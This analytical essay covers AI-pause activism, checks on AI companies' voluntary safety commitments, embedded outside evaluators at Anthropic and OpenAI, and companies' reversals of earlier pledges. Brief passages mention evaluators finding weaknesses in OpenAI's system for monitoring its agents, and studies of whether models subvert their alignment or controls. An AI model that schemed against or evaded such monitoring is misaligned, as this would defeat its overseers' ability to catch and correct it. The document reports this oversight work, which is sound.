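### The hunger strikes and the conditional pause

The campaign for a conditional pause is a good case for applying these ideas because its demand is simple and several chief executives have said something close to it.

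In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He told Futurism that AI companies should "stop the global race" towards dangerous AI. The strike lasted 30 days, and Anthropic did not pause AI development.

Trazzi, who later led Stop the AI Race, soon began a second hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London. His statement, which Remmelt (2025) reproduced in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*, called on everyone at the company to do all they could to stop the race. He also made a narrower request: that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive at the time, state publicly that the company would "halt the development of frontier AI models" if all the other major AI companies agreed to do so.

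Four months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, the Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause to let regulation and society catch up if every other big AI company was willing to pause too. "I think so," he replied (New Savanna, *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). He added that he had already said publicly that he wanted the companies to collaborate as they approached human-level AI.

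Hassabis's statement addresses the subject of Trazzi's demand but falls short of what Trazzi asked for. Hassabis said what he would argue for in a hypothetical situation, not that DeepMind would halt. On its page for the next protest, Stop The AI Race (2026) fairly described him as "open to" a conditional pause and noted that this had been the main request of the DeepMind protest. The group also cited Amodei's remark at Davos that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race.

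Nearly 200 people joined that protest on 21 March 2026, and about 400 joined a march in San Francisco on 11 July that ended at Google DeepMind. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) quoted the demand that the head of every major AI lab publicly commit to pausing frontier development "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) explained that he joined the July march because he admired the elegance of this demand, and that a march against AI in general would not have attracted him.

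Under the 2025 version, DeepMind would have to halt once all the others had *agreed* to, but the 2026 version requires each company to pause only when all the others actually pause. Every company could make that promise and keep training models while it waited for the others to stop, without breaking its word. To produce a pause, the promises would need a further step, such as a shared starting date. Trazzi seems to have had something like this in mind when he told Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, that "we can enforce" the pause once everyone has agreed to it.

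Anthropic has come closest to meeting the demand. In June 2026 it proposed research into systems that would let developers verify that others had slowed or stopped. If such systems existed, it wrote in a passage carried by Slashdot, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. In a post before the July march, Trazzi rightly objected that a company that "expects" to do something hasn't committed to it. Anthropic could carry on even if its conditions were met, and it wouldn't have broken a promise, only predicted its own behavior wrongly. "Slow down or temporarily pause" also leaves it free to choose the milder course. The statement does address verification, though, and without that no company could safely rely on its rivals' promises.

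Some critics considered it empty talk. Outlook Business quoted the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who thought Anthropic wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take" before its stock market flotation.

After the Hugging Face break-in in July, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also reported him saying that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. OpenAI had not promised to pause, and it did so because of a security breach rather than a protest.

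The language grew stronger in September, when Amodei (2026) called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the rate at which it improves its models. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right", and Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work. But Amodei had also explained that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He committed Anthropic to taking only one step alone, which was to admit embedded evaluators. Limiting the speed of progress would also require other companies and governments to act. In November Amodei went further and called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not get there first, that AI's benefits are great, and that developers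 can build it safely, though Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could be built safely.

Mowshowitz pointed out that the argument about authoritarian states seems to concern a pause that China doesn't join. He wanted Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that included everyone who mattered, which is almost exactly what the protesters had been asking since March.

None of these statements contains the promise that Stop the AI Race demanded. This is a little surprising, because the promise seems to require nothing of a company while even one rival refuses to pause. Executives may think it would still constrain them, since a company that had promised to join a pause would find it embarrassing to obstruct one. They may also not want to look like easy targets, which Johnston had listed among the hidden drawbacks of giving in. Or they may agree with Amodei that a pause would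 be a mistake.

After the September statements, Trazzi's group asked San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to enforce a pause in the city. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted only about two dozen people at a protest on the morning of Thursday 17 September.

### Was the DeepMind strike worthwhile?

Mikhail Samin, who shares the strikers' fear that AI could kill everyone, argued publicly during the strikes that they would not work. Samin wrote that a hunger strike can be powerful when the public already sees the cause as legitimate and the target will look like a villain for refusing. In Samin's view, these strikes did not meet that standard because a few outsiders were demanding something the companies would never realistically accept. Samin expected the strikes to marginalize the strikers' views further, and accused the strikers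 of "vibe-protesting", or acting out of desperation without a plan.

Trazzi answered that most of this applied to Reichstadter's strike rather than his own, and Samin agreed. Trazzi's demand was modest, and he thought it reasonable given what Hassabis had already said about safety. Samin still saw little value in it. He thought the other companies were very unlikely to agree to a pause unless the US government made them, so DeepMind's promise would help only by making its position known. He suggested asking DeepMind to call on the government to stop everyone instead. Another participant argued that the demand was useful precisely because the other companies were so unlikely to agree. DeepMind could accept it while giving up almost nothing, and its acceptance would give campaigners a major publicity victory.

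Trazzi counted several gains. Business Insider had published two articles about the strike within days, and he had given three more interviews in 24 hours. A second striker, Denys, had flown from Amsterdam to join him. Passers-by, including employees of Google, DeepMind and Meta, had encouraged him. Some months later he released a 22-minute documentary as his fuller answer to Samin. He also pointed to coverage in The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News and to support from DeepMind staff.

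None of these gains is a concession, or even what Gamson called acceptance, because DeepMind itself had granted nothing. They could still help the campaign win a concession later. By Johnston's rule, a company is more likely to give way the more refusing harms it, and press coverage, new recruits and sympathetic employees can all increase that harm. Employees probably matter most, because DeepMind can't easily replace them.

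Samin doubted even that, because some people at DeepMind already thought the danger was very great and could sympathise with a hunger striker without changing their work. Samin also argued that attention wasn't valuable in itself, since the public also pays attention to cranks. Another critic applied the logic of credible commitment to the strikers, arguing that if Trazzi wasn't prepared to die, DeepMind could safely ignore him, and if he was, he would be throwing away a life that could do more good in other ways.

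That criticism would be decisive if the strike had been a threat, but Trazzi mostly defended it as a way to gain publicity and allies, and it did bring press coverage and supportive conversations. Samin's point about alienation is harder to answer. Some people may have heard about the strike and thought worse of the cause, but they had no reason to stop and tell Trazzi, so the coverage and conversations can't show how many there were. Surveying the public or DeepMind's staff before and after the strike might have detected this.

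## How can outsiders tell whether a promise was kept?

Outsiders rarely see an AI company test a model or guard its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. To find out whether the company kept a promise, they can read what it publishes, ask it directly, or try to get someone inside to check. Most researchers start by reading, because anyone can do it and it doesn't need the company's permission.

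### Scoring sixteen companies on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen companies that had signed the 2023 commitments by July 2024, when Apple joined. The text of the commitments was too loose to score directly, since it mixes actions with the reasons for them and doesn't state how much a company has to do, so they split it into 30 indicators, with two to seven for each of the eight commitments. For the seventh commitment, on research into societal risks, they asked whether each company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, and takes steps to advance privacy and to protect children. Each company received one point or zero on each indicator, for 480 scores in all.

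The researchers looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and safety frameworks. They also used an AI search tool to find more documents, and read what it found. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent (25 out of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, with 13 per cent. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on safety: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Each scored at least 60 per cent. Companies that signed earlier also tended to do better.

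The Forum may deserve little of the credit. Its members build the kind of models that the commitments were written for, while several other signers largely don't develop models. In addition, four of the 30 indicators concern sharing information with governments and other companies, partly through a forum or something similar, so joining the Forum could itself have earned a company points.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and Cohere. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together earned about eight of the 48 available points (three indicators for each of the sixteen companies).

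The researchers gave a zero whenever they found no adequate document, whatever the company was doing in practice, so a zero does not show that a company left its weights unprotected. A developer that guards its weights well but never mentions it would score zero, the same as one that does nothing. A developer that publishes an excellent description of a security programme could get full marks even if its staff ignore the programme.

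Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without saying so. Only the sixth of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. A company might also have had good reasons to stay quiet, since details of its security could help a thief. The researchers reply that the companies made these promises in public and praised transparency, and that they could probably disclose more without harming themselves. This is a good argument for disclosure, since a company can confirm that it has a programme for detecting insider threats without explaining how the programme works, but it doesn't make silence evidence of a breach. The 17 per cent therefore measures how much of the promise the companies had documented, and outsiders don't know how much of it they had kept.

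The commitments also covered different models for different companies. For the first seven signers, they covered models more powerful than anything on the market in mid-2023. For the eight that signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than each company's own best. A company in the first group that never built anything better than GPT-4 could therefore score badly on testing without breaking its promise.

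The researchers recommend that companies report on their own promises, for example by publishing what they did about each one six months after making it. They also want companies to make clear in these reports whether they did anything they would not have done without the promise, which their published documents seldom reveal.

### Counting documents and grading them

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because each signer promised a public document, and outsiders can see whether it exists without interpreting a rubric. By METR's count, at least eight of the twenty signers still had no frontier safety policy in December 2025, ten months after the original deadline.

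Counting published policies does not separate good ones from poor ones, which is why The Midas Project's tracker gave grades. Amazon, for example, published a policy, so a count would record a promise kept. It was also among the six highest scorers on the White House commitments. But its policy is one of the four without conditions for halting development, so anyone grading it on the Seoul promise not to develop a model that is too risky would mark it down heavily.

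Amazon could fairly defend itself against the charge of having broken its promise by saying that its signature at Seoul already commits it to stop, whether or not its policy repeats the commitment. But if the policy doesn't state when Amazon would stop, an outsider would struggle to show that it should have stopped and didn't.

Asking companies directly can help outsiders tell whether a company that has published nothing about a promise has also done nothing to keep it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts gives developers letter grades. In July 2025 it published companies' answers to a survey that asked, among other things, whether they had commissioned outside tests of a model before release (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Companies that answered yes had to name the testers and the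 risks they had covered. OpenAI answered that the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested its models. It added that outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the versions it was considering for launch.

A company takes a bigger risk by answering such a question falsely than by leaving the subject off its website, and the testers it names can contradict it. But the answer is still the company's own account. Naming the organisations that tested a model doesn't show whether they had enough time to find anything. A year later, SecureBio complained of having too little time with the Astra model.

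The Index also ranked companies differently from the White House study. In its July 2025 edition, Anthropic had the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI had a C. OpenAI had come first in the White House study, which counted what companies disclosed about their commitments, but the Index's panel considered a wider range of conduct and judged the quality of what it found. The panel's grades are more useful for judging whether companies are careful enough, while the study is more useful for finding out which promises left public evidence.

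### The promise of employee-like access

Amodei has conceded that a company chooses what its published documents disclose, a limit that no rubric can remove. Anthropic's reports on its models and their risks run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him as admitting that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He proposed embedding outside evaluators, who could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company really follows the practices it claims to follow (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

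In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators, such as METR. The evaluators would verify that the company was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess models during training. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. In a post on X the same day, which The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026) reproduced, Amodei called the access "permanent" and "employee-level".

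Amodei was unusually specific about the terms. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops (Associated Press, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down*, 2026). They would see as much as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026). Anthropic could black out passages sensitive for security, legal or commercial reasons (Qubit, *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket*, 2026). But it could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable, and evaluators could approach staff directly (Infobae, *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció*, 2026).

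Altman replied within hours. He called committing to independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea, and we will do the same", and said OpenAI would have more to share soon, as quoted in Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). He named no evaluator, date or length of stay, and didn't mention publication. "The same" most naturally means what Amodei had just described, but if OpenAI wanted to do less, it could argue that Altman had endorsed only the general idea.

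Either version would have been a large change for OpenAI. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, its staff used the model through a remote connection, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what they published.

METR got more access after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI let it investigate with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. The planned two-day visit grew to six days over three visits, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data, Reuters reported. The researchers had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't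 look independent at all* (2026).

METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they disclosed that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for future access may soften its report even if no one at the company asks it to.

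### What the White House accord requires of evaluators

Seventeen days after the two pledges, Anthropic and OpenAI joined four other companies in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each signer agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, who would assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The clause doesn't specify how much the evaluator may see. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), although the companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards.

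Outsiders could check only parts of the accord. They might learn whether a company has made a board committee responsible for safety controls, and which evaluator it has hired. They can't see whether the internal monitoring works, or whether the internal team that checks the monitoring has any power. The external evaluator is supposed to find that out, but under the accord its reports go to the board committee, and the company decides whether anyone else reads them. A company could therefore comply fully with the accord even if the public learned little more than who its evaluator was.

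The accord set a second, much looser standard for OpenAI and Anthropic. They might meet it by hiring one evaluator to examine one set of controls for a few weeks, but that would hardly amount to employee-like access.

### The dispute over publication

Amodei had promised publication without editorial control, and a few days after his essay OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The negotiators also discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

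Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Because the sources were anonymous, outsiders can't tell who was right about where things stood on 5 October. One source also said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

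The companies had a real difficulty, because how a model was trained may be both a valuable secret and the best evidence of whether it is dangerous. A rule that protects all trade secrets would therefore let a company remove much of that evidence. In September, evaluators had set out minimum conditions for their work in the open letter that also argued against conflicts of interest. Its more than 200 signers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, wanted evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation.

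Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody tells them so. METR and Redwood's account of writing their Hugging Face report supports her claim.

### Anthropic's terms with METR

Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. Six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, according to CNA. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly question them as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers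 employee-level access*.

News reports differ on whether the exclusions limit what METR can see or only what it can publish. CNA reported that customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models would stay off limits to METR. UA.News, relaying a report by TechCrunch, described the same three categories as examples of what Anthropic may remove from METR's publications. If METR can study a model's architecture and only has to keep it secret, it could still take the architecture into account in its conclusions. If it can't see the architecture at all, it might miss a problem there.

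METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute in public. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

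The lowest tier looks inconsistent with Amodei's talk of publication without editorial control. But he had promised employee-like access to "a team" of embedded evaluators, and METR's six staff are a team. By that wording, Anthropic had kept most of its promise within five weeks. It will take years to find out whether the access is permanent.

Money affects the independence of evaluators too. Tom's Guide reported that Anthropic pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, directly and was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. A company therefore can't punish METR for a harsh report by withholding a fee, but it can still end METR's access.

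METR has since published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. The first is only weak evidence of what the terms allow, because it came out five days after Anthropic announced them and METR had probably begun it before the announcement. The terms will be better tested when METR's staff find something inside Anthropic that the company had not planned to disclose.

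### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI had already let one employee of METR and one of Redwood spend three weeks that autumn attacking the system it uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR reported on 22 October that the two had found several new weaknesses in it.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the assessors in its November agreements (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) would receive some of the resources its own researchers use. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models. The terms differ for each organisation.

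Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month investigation of whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo will ask whether training rewards this behaviour, whether strong tests can provoke it, whether it has happened while OpenAI used the models internally, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose its intellectual property.

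According to terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee told Apollo that managers had ignored a bad test result, Apollo would have to find the record on its own or ask the company to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but readers would not know what had been left out.

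METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the access that OpenAI agrees to. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less access than METR had proposed in October. METR said then that researchers would ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in outline on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

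Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps, using models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz thought this seemed a lot like contract work, and the description supports his view. An outside firm that helps a company find faults in its models may make those models safer, but its main job isn't to inform the public.

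The table compares the September pledges with what each company later agreed to.

| | Pledges of 12 September | Anthropic and METR, October | OpenAI and its four assessors, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Amodei: check safety practices and commitments, report incidents, assess models in training | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Study the alignment of models and the monitoring of their behaviour |
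| Access | Both: employee-like. Amodei: similar to internal risk teams | Six staff, with roughly the access of internal risk teams | Selected models, data, documents and staff, varying by assessor; no internal messages |
| Duration | Amodei: ongoing and permanent. Altman: unstated | No end date reported | Four months for Apollo; OpenAI calls the programme a first phase |
| Funding | Left open | METR takes no payment | METR takes no payment |
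| Right to publish | Amodei: no editorial control by the company. Altman: unstated | No veto; METR can dispute redactions publicly | Publication after OpenAI redacts confidential information; Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions |
| Exclusions | Amodei: sensitive security, legal and commercial details | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | For Apollo, whatever OpenAI withholds as infeasible to share, insecure or proprietary |

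The difference in tasks has received less attention than the difference in access, but it matters more for judging whether promises were kept. Amodei wanted evaluators to check that a company was following its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI's assessors will mostly study its models and the systems that monitor them. They may discover that a model is deceptive or that a monitor misses things, but they could do all of this well without learning whether OpenAI applies its published safety policy when a launch date is close.

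### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible assessors and gave them valuable questions to investigate. He finds it plausible that the agreements satisfy the White House accord, but says they don't satisfy Altman's pledge. Because OpenAI linked the agreements to the accord and didn't mention the pledge, he suspects that the company is retreating from the stronger commitment, though he hopes the pilot will lead to it.

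Other critics focus on assessors' limited access to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. Von Arx argues that employees tell evaluators what the evaluators have overlooked. Assessors who can request only the documents they already know about may never hear of an important one, and without access to the internal messaging system, they can't come across it by accident either.

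Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, called Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak knows the subject well but isn't neutral, because OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers in October. The company said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected that an investigation isn't independent if the company under investigation can set different terms for each assessor.

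OpenAI points to the lack of standards for such work, but it also defends the access it gives assessors. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving them deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, and had chosen those most important for testing safety claims. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can ask the company to confirm things they have learned informally.

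There is a good case for counting the pilot as progress. In June, METR worked through a remote connection and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. In the summer, three researchers had six days on site to investigate the most serious incident in the company's history. Apollo now has six people for four months and an explicit right to tell the public what it could not examine, which makes the limits of its reports much easier to judge. A narrow question may also require less access. A team studying whether a particular training method rewards deception can do much of its work without reading the company's messages. Limited assignments can produce useful results, such as the weaknesses found in OpenAI's monitoring system in October.

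These arguments show that OpenAI is more open than it was, but Altman promised employee-like access. An employee studying risk at OpenAI would not normally need permission to have a serious conversation with a colleague, or have to leave after four months. On the terms announced in November, OpenAI has begun to do what it agreed to at the White House but has not yet provided the access Altman promised.

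Altman set no deadline, so OpenAI can still argue that the rest is coming. If Apollo's team began work in November, its four months will end around March 2027. OpenAI will then have to decide whether to extend the arrangement. It could let assessors speak freely to staff, show them its internal messages, or ask one of them to check its conduct against its published commitments. Any of these changes would support its claim that this was only a first phase, while renewing the same terms would make Korbak's explanation more likely.

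## When has a company gone back on its word?

Altman's promise of employee-like access has no deadline, so nobody can yet show that OpenAI has broken it. The evidence is clearer when a company changes the promise itself, though the company will usually call the change an update and its critics a betrayal. A reversal happens when a company withdraws or weakens a commitment, or ends the conduct that the commitment led to, even if it has good reasons.

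### Five ways to take back a promise

| What the company does | What would show it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraws the promise openly | The company's own announcement | Anthropic drops its pause commitment in February 2026 |
| Deletes it quietly | Saved copies of the page from before and after | OpenAI removes a ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 |
| Weakens the wording | A line-by-line comparison of the two versions | Anthropic widens its escape clause in October 2024 |
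| Reinterprets the same words | What the company said they meant at the time | Anthropic staff treat the pause as a firm promise in 2023 and as open to revision in 2026 (disputed) |
| Leaves the text alone and doesn't do what it says | Internal records, staff, outside assessors or an admission | Anthropic finishes a round of tests three days late in 2024 |

Quiet deletion is easy to prove if somebody has saved the old page. Reporters who compared OpenAI's usage policy before and after January 2024 saw that the company had removed the broader language about the military, though the policy still barred customers from developing weapons.

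Some changes fall between open withdrawal and quiet deletion. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define its tests for each level of dangerous capability by the time it developed models at the level below. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records this. However, on a web page that summarises each revision, Anthropic (2026) called the same version minor updates and mentioned only the more general commitment that replaced the old one, so someone who read only that page would not have known that anything had been dropped.

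Non-performance is the hardest to detect from outside, and sometimes the best evidence is the company's own admission. In October 2024 Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of the first version of its policy. For example, it had missed a three-month testing deadline by three days, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also extended the testing interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That may be true, but the longer interval also made the promise easier to keep.

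### Google's pledge on weapons

The campaign against Google's part in Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage programme, began in 2018, and an observer could reach different verdicts on it at different dates since then.

In spring 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter telling Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They wanted him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned.

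Google largely met the first demand and partly met the second. In June it told staff that it would let the contract lapse in 2019. Days later Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out several uses, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. He said Google would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training, so the pledge was much narrower than the policy the employees had asked for.

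After one year, the campaign looked like a success. The Maven contract had lapsed, and in October 2018 Google had withdrawn from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. The withdrawal is the best evidence that the pledge affected Google's conduct, although the company also said it lacked some of the required certifications.

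Google's defence business grew again while the pledge was still in force. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Google as one of four companies to share cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion. Selling computing services to the armed forces didn't in itself breach the pledge, which had never covered all military work. But outsiders couldn't rule out a breach, because they couldn't see everything the Pentagon did with those services.

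On 4 February 2025, nearly seven years after the employees' letter, Google removed the list of forbidden uses that the campaign had won. In a post that day, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together. They did not draw attention to the missing pledge. In the new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but it no longer ruled out weapons by name.

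After eight years the result looked even worse. In April 2026 Google made an agreement with the Pentagon that covered classified work, despite a letter from employees opposing it. Employees had also seen that they could lose their jobs for protesting, since Google had dismissed dozens of staff in 2024 after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

The later losses don't cancel what the campaign achieved in 2018. Google left Maven, and for more than six years employees who objected to a weapons project could cite a published rule against it. The campaign achieved less than it seemed to have in 2019, but more than Google's position in 2026 alone would suggest. It still failed by the employees' own standard, that Google should never build warfare technology, because the change didn't last.

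### Who took over Project Maven?

Project Maven continued without Google, whose contract had reportedly been worth about $9 million. Palantir, a data-analysis company that does much of its business with the US government, took over a central part of the work. In May 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion.

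How much this displacement counts against a campaign depends on the campaign's aim. Employees who didn't want to work for a company in the business of war got what they wanted from the Maven decision, regardless of who did the work next, but those who wanted less AI in drone warfare got a delay at most.

Displacement can also be incomplete. Google had some of the world's best image-recognition researchers in 2018, so its departure may have delayed the Pentagon's project or lowered its quality, even though the project survived. Displacement can make matters worse if the company that takes over is less careful than the one that left. Anthropic used that risk to justify giving up its promise to pause.

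### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model at ASL-3 would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and Anthropic would have to guard it well enough that terrorists or criminal groups were unlikely to steal it. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release if it could build a model before it could meet the safety requirements for the model's level.

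Several details made this look like a firm promise. Anthropic said that when it assigned a level, it would not excuse its own models because rivals' models were dangerous too. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen it substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on the British government's proposals, said the company was "unilaterally adopting" these measures and called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable of them.

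Anthropic did reserve the right to amend the policy. Its board had to approve any changes, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance. The company expected most changes to be incremental.

Anthropic made the escape clause much wider in October 2024. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

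Anthropic could now relax its safeguards in response to a careless competitor, rather than only in an emergency such as a rogue state being about to cause a catastrophe. It put the new clause in a footnote, and the changelog for that version lists eleven changes but not this one. The opening page still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The main text still included a promise to pause training if a new model's abilities called for ASL-3 security before that security was ready.

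### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Version 3.0 replaced the whole document on 24 February 2026.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if safeguards fall behind, subject to the escape clause | No general commitment; a duty to delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by states | Expected for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
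| AI that could do a junior researcher's job | A written case that Anthropic had reduced the risk of misaligned goals | No separate threshold or required case |
| Public reporting | Summaries of tests and safeguards with each release | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some internal models too |
| Safety goals | Set by the required safeguards | A public Roadmap of goals that do not bind the company |
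| Notice of changes | Published before they take effect | Published before or on the day they take effect |

Anthropic also kept its anonymous channel for reporting breaches and a roughly annual outside check on whether it had followed its procedures. It added a requirement for external review of a Risk Report, but only if the report covers a very capable model and the public version leaves out important information.

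In the first of the two remaining situations, Anthropic has a very capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make that argument. It must delay until it matches their level of safety. Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often not have enough information to tell whether either situation applies. Neither covers the case that worried people most, a close race in which some competitors are careless.

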